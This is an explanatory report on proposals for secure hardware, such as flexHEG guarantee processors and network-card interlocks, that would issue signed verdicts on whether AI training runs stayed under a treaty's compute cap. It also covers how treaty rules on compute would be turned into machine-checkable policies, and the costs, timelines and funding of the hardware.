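# AI treaty compliance verdicts computed inside secure chips

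## What is an on-chip compliance verdict, and why would a treaty want one?

An on-chip compliance verdict is a signed pass or fail result about the work an AI chip has done. Secure hardware built into the chip or mounted beside it would release the result. AI governance researchers have proposed such verdicts as a way for states to check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty. No such treaty exists, and most of the hardware exists only as a design.

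Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and is used to measure computing work. One state, the host, has finished a training run in its own data centre. The other, the verifier, wants to know whether the run stayed under the cap. The host is willing to prove that it did, but will not hand over the model, the data or the code.

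Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a body of data. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Developers do both on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's H100, and connect thousands of them into clusters. If one H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for training, it would take almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand would take 29 days. The cap therefore applies to what a whole cluster does over weeks, and the evidence of compliance is spread across thousands of chips.

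Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for counting operations: large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, states can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. Law already uses compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer, though it does not forbid the run. Developers report their own training compute, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on those reports in the EU, the United States or Britain. A domestic regulator can perhaps accept self-reported figures because it has courts and fines behind it, but a rival state has neither.

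The verifier wants proof that the host complied, while the host wants to protect its secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work unless it can trust that others are doing the same, because it would fall behind if it held back alone. They also observe that states have historically accepted verification only where the methods did not leak dangerous secrets. The verifier's engineers could settle the 10^25 question by entering the data centre, copying the logs and rerunning pieces of the job, but that access could also let them copy the file of weights, which would give them the model. If the host instead sent a letter stating that it complied, no secrets would leak, but the verifier would have no proof.

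A verdict is meant to ease this conflict by moving the check inside the host's data centre, where the secrets already are. The two states would first agree on a treaty policy, a machine-readable version of the rule. Hardware at the accelerators would then record operations as they ran, add them up across the cluster and compare the total with the cap. Only the result would leave the data centre, along with whatever the verifier needs to tie it to particular devices, a time period and a version of the policy. In the proposal known as flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a small auditable processor beside each accelerator would do this work. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that can establish that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else, but they remain inefficient for large training runs.

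The idea relies on tools that the computer industry already uses. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from it. A host can therefore hand over the hash of its training data without disclosing the data, and if it later swaps the data, the hash will no longer match. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs a message with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

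The remaining tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter its contents. The H100 has one. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that customers can run private work on machines they don't own. For a treaty, a TEE would have to do more. It would have to protect the check from the host, which owns the machine and can drill into it, and also protect the host's model and data from the verifier.

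How well a verdict works also depends on how the host might cheat. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. Against a covert adversary, the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it is likely to leave traces. Ansari argues for this standard of tamper evidence, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model. A verdict is much less useful against an overt adversary, which can disconnect the hardware. The verifier would still notice that passing verdicts had stopped arriving and could respond, but the training run would continue unless the hardware could also switch off the accelerators.

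### Three claims behind one pass

A verifier who acts on a pass accepts three separate claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

1. The device checked the rule correctly. The treaty policy has to mean what the treaty text means, and the code has to run as written. If the policy counts only 16-bit arithmetic and the host trains in 8-bit, the total comes out too low and the host gets a pass that it should not have.
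2. The check covered the real workload. Every operation that went into the model has to be in the count. Ansari relates an example from a RAND analysis: a developer could in theory have passed off the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 unrelated runs of 10^22 each. All 58 counts could be exact.
3. Nobody forged the result. The pass has to come from genuine hardware that the host has not modified. A host that extracts the private key can sign as many passes as it likes with no check behind them. Attestation, signed evidence about which device and which software produced a message, addresses part of this.

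These claims need different kinds of evidence. Auditors can gain confidence in the check by reading its code, but they can't learn from the code whether a second cluster contributed to the run. Even if the code is correct and the count is complete, the verdict can't be trusted if the signing key has leaked.

Baker and colleagues argue that a host trying to avoid detection will attack whichever part of a verification system is least likely to expose it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part. This applies to on-chip verdicts too. If, hypothetically, the verifier would notice a faulty check 99% of the time, an incomplete count 95% of the time and a forgery 20% of the time, the overall chance of detection would be about 20%, and better auditing of the code would not raise it. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb misses the case where a host commits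 small violations at several points that add up to a large one.

### What a pass leaves out

Even a perfect verdict covers only the chips that produce one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under a control regime. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

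- preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that chips already under monitoring do not break the agreement;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means following newly made chips from the factory into monitored sites;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding chips that already exist and that nobody has declared.

Verdicts serve only to prevent escape, and they would not be enough on their own. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient also includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, reruns of declared work and, as a last resort, complete shutdown of the facility. They expect shutdown to work even if everything else fails, but still see a use for on-chip checks. Reliable checks, they argue, let permitted work continue and lower the cost of monitoring, which makes states more likely to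 join. Four of the eight sets of treaty proposals that they compare include on-chip verification.

Hidden computing capacity is a large gap in treaty monitoring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Drawing on these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

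Ten thousand H100s is also enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at the rate assumed earlier. Half as many chips, in a building that satellites might well miss, would take about two months, while every declared accelerator in the country could keep issuing truthful passes. A lower cap makes hidden clusters harder to find, because they fit in smaller buildings and there are more of those to search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first sub-problem to become intractable as the threshold falls. If states could track every new chip, they would need to find hidden capacity only once, when a country joins the agreement.

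Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Many chips already in use lack the security features a verdict requires. Monitoring devices outside the chip might cover some of these chips, but whether they could cover all of them is an open question.

A verdict also cannot show that the cap was the right rule. Baker and colleagues distinguish proving that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations from showing that this number has anything to do with the danger. Ansari lists ways to gain capability that a training threshold may not catch. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute. It can distil a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Or it can use far more computation at inference, where a cap on training does not apply. Depending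 on how the treaty counts computation, a developer could use any of these methods and still pass, even with hardware that works correctly.

### Where things stand in late 2026

A treaty that could use verdicts looks politically distant. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral AI dialogue, and their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

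American legislation has moved further, but on a narrower question. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which calls for mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Those mechanisms would check where a chip is, but a chip in its approved location could be running anything.

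Ansari rates 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. On-chip counting of FLOP, proof of what a training run contained and flexHEG are all rated "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Nobody has fabricated a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack. Physical inspection of data centres is an exception, since Ansari counts it among the core mechanisms for a treaty and it is deployable now. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. But Baker and colleagues reached a compatible view a year earlier. They expect that a determined state could get around on-chip checks until much more research is done.

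There may also be little time to put these mechanisms in place. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Work begun in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. States can require such hardware only while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage erodes by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

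Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues, who designed flexHEG, as confident that some variant of the design is technically feasible, though they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. But they judge that fully automatic compliance checking on the device is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

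## What hardware would compute the verdict?

Hardware on or near each accelerator has to do the counting. Ansari distinguishes three architectures: performance counters that accelerators already contain, thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits spread over the chip, and a single extra processor in a protective casing, which is the flexHEG design. They differ in cost, and even more in what a host would have to do to corrupt the count.

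The counters are the cheapest option because they already exist. An H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and it measures power use and the traffic over NVLink (the fast links between neighbouring accelerators) and PCIe (the slower, general-purpose connection to the rest of the server). A manufacturer could add logic that compares these measurements with a licensed maximum. But the counters are a debugging tool and firmware can access them, so a host that subverts the firmware might be able to report a false total. Ansari considers this the weakest architecture against an adversary.

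James Petrie, a co-author of all the flexHEG reports, has designed the distributed architecture at the circuit level. Each small block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, a regulator signs a licence with its private key, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired into its read-only memory. If the allowance runs out, the block stops the piece of essential logic it controls, and the chip begins to make errors. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. This is consistent with Ansari's figure of less than 1% of the chip's area.

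A host would have to defeat a great many blocks to free one chip, although each block sits on the chip's surface without a casing. The bigger limitation for a treaty is that the blocks measure only how much work a chip does. They could shut down a chip without a licence, but they couldn't show whether last month's operations and this month's went into the same model.

The flexHEG design does aim to answer questions like that. Putting everything in one guarantee processor makes the device easier to protect and audit, but one successful attack then defeats the whole device. Ansari suggests using repurposed counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification.

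### The flexHEG programme

David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came up with the original concept, in which every chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. Its software would be flawless and nobody could breach its casing, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turned this into an engineering sketch in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their design puts the accelerator and a "secure processor" in one enclosure, which would destroy the accelerator if anyone tampered with the enclosure.

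ARIA then commissioned a series of three reports, all dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the treaty uses. In these reports, the secure processor is called the guarantee processor, and the definition of a flexHEG is looser than before. A device that only reports also counts, and automatic enforcement is optional.

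The overview gives two reasons for moving away from Dalrymple's version. First, a chip cannot observe malicious intent. Second, that version requires more trust than anyone could justify placing in a technology before it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations, which rules out the perfect privacy promised in the original concept.

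### From measurement to signed verdict

Petrie and Aarne list several sources for the measurements a guarantee processor starts from. The most revealing is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the accelerator, which holds the weights and intermediate results. A processor that can read this memory could take snapshots or check the host's claims about a model's architecture. It could also watch the kernels, the small programs the server sends to the accelerator, but these are good evidence only if the accelerator executes them faithfully. Network traffic shows how accelerators are working together, and performance counters give totals. Power draw is a much cruder signal, but a host can't easily falsify it without physical changes. Using several sources helps because a host that lies has to keep all of them consistent.

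The guarantee processor is far too small to repeat all of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (parallel computing units) on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. That would be enough for spot checks, in which the host's software declares each operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random portion of the result and compares the two.

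In a run that spans many accelerators, each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to the intermediate results it sends on, recording how much computation went into them. Petrie and colleagues give the example of three devices that contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to a result K. A guarantee processor could merge their receipts into one for the total, using a FLOP log to avoid counting the same work twice. It could then replace the total with the statement that K took fewer than L FLOP, and sign that statement with its private key. If L is the treaty's cap, the verifier learns little more than that the run complied. The host passes the verdict on, since a flexHEG's basic functions do not require contact with any authority.

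### Why the data path matters

All of this assumes that the measurements are genuine, which depends on where the guarantee processor sits. One cheap option is a device in a spare PCIe slot that reads the accelerator's memory directly. But its readings pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated host may be able to fake them. For example, a host might feed the device a recording of a permitted inference job while the accelerator was busy training.

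An interlock removes some of that freedom. It is a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator, and the guarantee processor reads from it directly. The host therefore can't send one stream of data to the interlock and another to the accelerator, and if it alters the stream, it alters its own computation. Encryption between interlocks would keep the host from changing data on the way from one enclosure to the next.

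Petrie and Aarne see another advantage in the interlock's ability to treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock's designers need to know less about the accelerator's internal workings, so they could adapt the interlock to a new accelerator faster and with less help from a manufacturer that wants to guard its secrets.

An interlock monitors only network traffic, but an accelerator can do a great deal of arithmetic on data already in its memory. To check that work, the guarantee processor still needs an internal source of information, such as memory readings or counters. Petrie and Aarne say research is needed on how hard it would be to fake the whole record of a workload if the network data were genuine but the host could falsify the memory readings.

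Moving the interlock closer to the chip would expose more of the work, but the interlock would have to handle more traffic. An H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe towards the wider network. An interlock on the memory path would expose nearly all of the work, but it would have to keep up with more than 20 times the traffic of one on the PCIe path.

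### The case for the network card

Petrie and Aarne regard the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, as the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Traffic between servers already passes through it, and it can also read accelerator memory. Modern versions contain programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. Data-centre owners can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator, as Amazon is doing in its version of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. Amazon's Nitro system already uses the network card as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines.

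The main practical obstacle is that the largest cloud companies have built their own network hardware and procedures for configuring clusters. Petrie and Aarne think replacing these with a flexHEG version would be possible but costly.

The network card also misses traffic inside an NVL72, where accelerators exchange data through NVLink switches, so a card-based interlock would treat the rack as a single unit. This may not matter much for a high cap. Seventy-two accelerators at the H100 rate assumed earlier would take 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and nearly four years at three times that rate, so a host that wanted to finish sooner would have to spread the run over several racks and send data through the cards. But one rack at the H100 rate could reach a cap of 10^23 FLOP on its own in 40 days. The interlock would also have to cover the separate network that carries saved weights to storage,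 or the host could move a half-trained model out that way.

### Four routes into the data centre

A guarantee processor doesn't have to be a new chip. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding flexHEG functions to accelerators, from new silicon to ordinary software.

| Route | What it could assure | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware, on the accelerator's chip or circuit board | The best access to data, and signals that a host can hardly alter because they stay inside the chip | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation, and cannot reach chips already sold |
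| Retrofitted hardware, added to a server or swapped for an existing part | Independent measurements on existing accelerators, and control over traffic if the part is an interlock | The host may be able to separate it from the accelerator, and the extra assembly step needs guarding |
| Firmware on processors already in the machine | Checks or licences without new parts, on devices that run only code the manufacturer has signed | Outsiders find proprietary chips hard to audit, and physical attacks can defeat the signature check |
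| Software in a TEE | A signed record of the code and data that the host loaded | Cannot stop the host from running other software, and probably fails against a sophisticated host with physical access |

The firmware route may be more capable than it sounds, because accelerators already contain suitable processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, one of which has full access to the rest of the chip. The route's weakness is that an attacker with physical access can replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. On a device without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed.

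In 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing the software route, which uses trusted execution environments (TEEs). In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at startup, and a session key signs any later code and data. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. Reaching a verdict while keeping the logs private would need an additional, automated check. Petrie and Aarne recommend TEE software for developing such checks before dedicated hardware is ready, and as a stopgap for treaties if inspectors and intelligence agencies back it up.

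Integrated hardware is the slowest route. Petrie and Aarne estimate the delay by adding two intervals. The first is the time needed to change all the leading accelerator designs, which might be 1 to 4 years, a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. The second is how long older chips stay useful for frontier development after a new generation launches, which they put at 2.7 to 3.9 years based on Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia computing power. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years.

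The timeline starts when a manufacturer begins active work. If one began in January 2027, flexHEG chips would displace the others between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, but it is not independent support, because Aarne co-wrote the report it comes from.

The displacement figure also depends on installed computing power continuing to grow fast (it was growing about 2.3-fold a year). If growth slows, old chips stay relevant for longer. Even a chip that no longer matters at the frontier can contribute to a run that exceeds a fixed cap of 10^25 operations. The parties to a treaty with such a cap might therefore have to wait longer than 7.9 years or find another way to monitor the old chips.

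Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Integrated hardware could not have met that date even if a manufacturer had started the month their report appeared. This is a large part of the argument for network cards and firmware, which they think could reach data centres in 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. Otherwise, deployment has to wait for the accelerator designers.

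### Reporting, blocking and disabling

A guarantee processor that can block computation can stop a violation, whereas if it only reports, the host can still break the rule and go without a pass. Petrie and colleagues described an interlock that keeps the accelerator from executing any instruction that the processor has not marked as permitted. If combining several intermediate results would take a model past 10^25 FLOP, the processor would refuse permission and the run could not continue. Blocking is reversible, but the most drastic option is to disable the accelerator permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip when sensors detect an intrusion.

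Reporting demands much less of the hardware than blocking does. Tamper evidence is enough against a covert adversary, and software updates can be voluntary because each signed result identifies the version of the rules it refers to. With blocking hardware, a host could avoid a new rule by declining to install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires and specifies a minimum software version, so that the accelerator stops working if the host ignores the update for too long. Blocking hardware also needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an intruder can disable the guarantee processor.

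Mistakes are also more serious when the hardware does more than report. A false alarm leads to questions if the hardware only reports, halts a training run if it blocks training, and destroys an expensive chip if it disables chips.

As a middle option, a regulator could renew licences only after auditors had received evidence that past use complied with the rules. Firmware and TEE software could together implement this on existing machines. It would give the verifier some control over future use, within the limits of the machines' physical security.

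Blocking gives a treaty a lasting commitment. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues argue that even a powerful state could not easily abandon a rule that its own chips enforced, although a state with chip factories could gradually leave by making chips without the mechanism. They also point out that reporting alone gives states no new coercive power. Reporting may be enough for the training cap, where a verifier wants to know whether a run stayed under 10^25 and can respond if it did not. It would not be enough if a single violation could do irreversible harm.

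### What would it cost to check all the traffic?

The main engineering objection is that the interlock could slow the whole cluster, because accelerators spend much of their time moving data and the interlock would have to inspect, authenticate or encrypt every byte. Petrie and Aarne published a rough estimate of the encryption overhead. A year later, Ansari called the performance overhead an open question that the published literature had not addressed, which is slightly too strong given that estimate.

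They start from AES-256, a standard cipher, with an authentication step that lets the receiver detect altered data. Together these take about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

For the 900 gigabytes a second on NVLink, this comes to about 3%. Encrypting all memory traffic would take 11%, and encrypting only the PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne suggest elsewhere that developers might tolerate an added cost of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. The encryption figures measure capacity, not cost, but if the costs were similar, developers might accept a network-card interlock without a mandate, while one on NVLink would need regulation and one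 on the memory path would need high-level political support.

They propose to limit delay by doing most of the encryption before the data arrives. The cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits in advance, so the hardware only has to combine it with the data as they pass. Authentication takes longer, but its result can be sent separately afterwards. If that were still too slow, the interlock could authenticate only a random sample of the traffic.

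These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the figure of 75 operations could be far off for a particular circuit. They also leave out the work of checking the rule itself. Nvidia's encryption of PCIe traffic on the H100 adds delay, so the near-zero figure depends on better hardware. The objection seems answerable for the network card, but much less so for the memory path, where the interlock could monitor the most data.

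Reliability is also a worry, because any component added to the data path is one more thing that can fail. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, was already interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

### Prototypes and money

The flexHEG reports briefly mention prototype hardware. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an ongoing effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. Its hardware and software were to be open source, and it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne referred to an existing flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside at high resolution. In these passages, neither report names the builder or gives results.

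Ansari's statement that no working prototype exists seems to conflict with this, but both can be right. A power meter can help check an accelerator's activity, but it is far short of an interlock that follows data across a cluster and signs a verdict. It is unclear how much progress anyone had made toward such an interlock by late 2026.

More is on record about the funders. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes a grant round to show that the technology is feasible, with money from Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Longterm Wiki, a site that aggregates grant records, lists $778,000 from that round for a project at a company called Earendil on its page *General support of Security Layers Project*. It also lists $500,000 from Tallinn to Saturn Data in 2024 for prototyping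 flexHEGs, but this does not establish that Saturn Data built the power-measuring device. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offered a further $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures across the whole family of on-chip mechanisms.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG for leading accelerators would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their plan has four parts: a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, an accurate record of each workload, and software that checks the record against a rule. The time estimates for these parts add up to 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the sophisticated checks prove hard, not counting the work of fitting them together. The two listed grants total less than $1.3 million. Grants of that size are enough for early prototypes but not for the system Petrie and Aarne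 describe, though other funding may well exist.

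## How does a treaty rule become a check that a machine can run?

Even a finished guarantee processor would need a rule precise enough to run as code. Two governments could sign a treaty that says "no model may be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP", but a programmer turning that sentence into a treaty policy would first need to know what counts as one model, which operations count, when the counting starts and stops, and how to treat data that comes from outside.

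In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set the same threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting, and it applied from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether developers had to count fine-tuning. People can argue about a gap like that in court, but a guarantee processor would have to either count fine-tuning or exclude it.

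### Fixing the terms

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) answer many of these questions for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wrote them for developers who estimate their own compute, not for a machine. But a treaty would have to answer each of the same questions.

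It is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers fine-tune models, distil them and merge their weights. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run (the long first stage that builds general abilities) as work on the same model. Different rules apply if another company modifies it. That suits a regulator that imposes duties on companies, but in a treaty it could let one company train a model to just under the cap and hand the weights to another in the same country for further training. A treaty policy would probably have to track the weights, whoever holds them.

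The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes evaluations, experiments that only taught the researchers something, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score another model's outputs, and of the larger "parent" model in distillation. To apply these exclusions, a machine would need information about why each operation took place, which a total doesn't contain.

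Numerical precision is simpler, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a developer who switched to 8-bit could reach the cap in about half the time. Chips can also calculate with integers, and a policy that counted only floating-point operations (FLOP) would miss that work. The American order avoided this by counting both kinds.

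The Commission starts counting at the large pre-training run and ignores smaller experimental runs before it. Someone has to judge which run is the large one, but a machine needs an event it can detect, such as an accelerator powering up. The count also has no natural end, because a model that passed in March could exceed the cap after more training in June. A verdict would therefore have to refer to one version of the weights.

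Data from outside are a problem because human-written text took no FLOP to produce, while synthetic text may have taken a great many. A guarantee processor could not distinguish the two from their bytes alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could record a hash of everything that enters, so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from. Without such a rule, a host could bring in the results of earlier computation as if they were ordinary data.

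The parties would also have to agree on how to measure the total. The European Commission accepts an estimate based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model used 370,000 H100-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. With 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can also start from the model:

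C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

The two methods can give different results for the same run. If the chips repeat calculations to save memory, a hardware measurement may include the extra work, but the second formula will not. That formula also holds only for some dense models, in which every weight is used to process every token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines both methods for the Commission's research service. The summary in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* mentions that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed.

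The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP could really be 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If a treaty allowed the same margin but had to ensure that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, its policy could pass only runs with an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Writing the rule down

Once the parties had settled the terms, they would need to write them in a format that software can read. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) finds that neither the EU AI Act nor the main AI governance standards provide one. It adapts OSCAL, an American standard that stores security requirements and the evidence that they are met as structured files. The adapted version adds 16 properties for AI systems and generates evidence while a model trains. Its developers tested it on a credit-scoring model and a system for analysing medical images.

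Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that AI developers can realistically comply with regulation only by using algorithms that run throughout a system's life. Nobody had yet specified how such algorithms should behave, so Marino and Lane set out design goals for them and describe a benchmark dataset that could test them.

This work helps with the format of a treaty policy, but it starts from domestic regulation, where the developer's own software can produce the evidence. Under a treaty, the guarantee processor would have to gather or check the evidence itself.

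### How much must the developer declare?

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a workload against a policy. The most familiar is to keep logs for a later audit. The hardware would take snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random moments and store their hashes. At the audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, which must match the hashes, along with the code and input data that explain how the memory changed between snapshots.

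Logging would hardly change the developer's daily work, but the audit would expose nearly everything a verdict is supposed to protect. Skilled engineers might also need a lot of time to check that nobody had designed the workload to hide a violation. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable.

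Automatic scanning requires the least from developers. They would run their usual code, and the guarantee processor would try to classify it from signs such as power use, memory use and the pattern of traffic between accelerators. Even rare mistakes would be awkward, because a developer whose compliant run failed the scan might not want to reveal that run to prove that it complied. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show the verifier a different, harmless workload that triggers the same false alarm.

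A host that knows how the classifier works can also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret from a state would be difficult, and impossible under a treaty that required an open design. But the parties could keep old usage logs and run each improved classifier over them, so a host that wanted to avoid being caught would also have to fool classifiers developed later.

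The software framework is much stricter. The hardware would accept work only through an approved set of functions, and developers would have to adapt their code to it. The framework might require them to enter the model's size before starting a run, which would make a cap on size trivial to check. It could also leave out functions that a violation would need. This would avoid false alarms, but developers would lose any technique that the framework didn't support. Building the framework on an existing tool such as PyTorch, which many AI developers already use, would save effort but could bring in security flaws, because PyTorch's developers didn't design it for this purpose.

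A framework might suit a treaty that permits only certain training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it between 10^22 and 10^24. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Under the draft, inspectors would check this, but a framework that offered only the approved methods could do part of their job.

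Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the most ambitious research into the fourth approach, the declared compute graph. The developer's software would declare each operation in a standard form, for example "multiply these two blocks of numbers and store the result here" or "send this block to that accelerator". The compute graph links every block of data to the operations that produced it. The guarantee processor would check the graph against the policy without showing the graph to the verifier.

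Developers would have to make these declarations for everything they ran, but software could automate much of this. PyTorch already produces compute graphs, and accelerators perform a fairly small range of operations on large blocks of numbers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the description language and the system for checking it would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate accelerator programs automatically would take another 4.

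### Before the run or during it

A developer could declare the whole graph before starting (a static declaration) or declare each operation as it happens (a dynamic one). A static declaration would let the guarantee processor block a forbidden run before it began, but it works only if the list of operations does not depend on the data. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the route depends on the token, so nobody can list the exact operations in advance.

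The developer could submit the program itself instead of a list, but no checker can predict the total number of operations for every program. For example, a program might train a model until its error falls below some target, which may never happen. A checker that could always predict the total could also tell which programs never stop, and no algorithm can do that for every possible program. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

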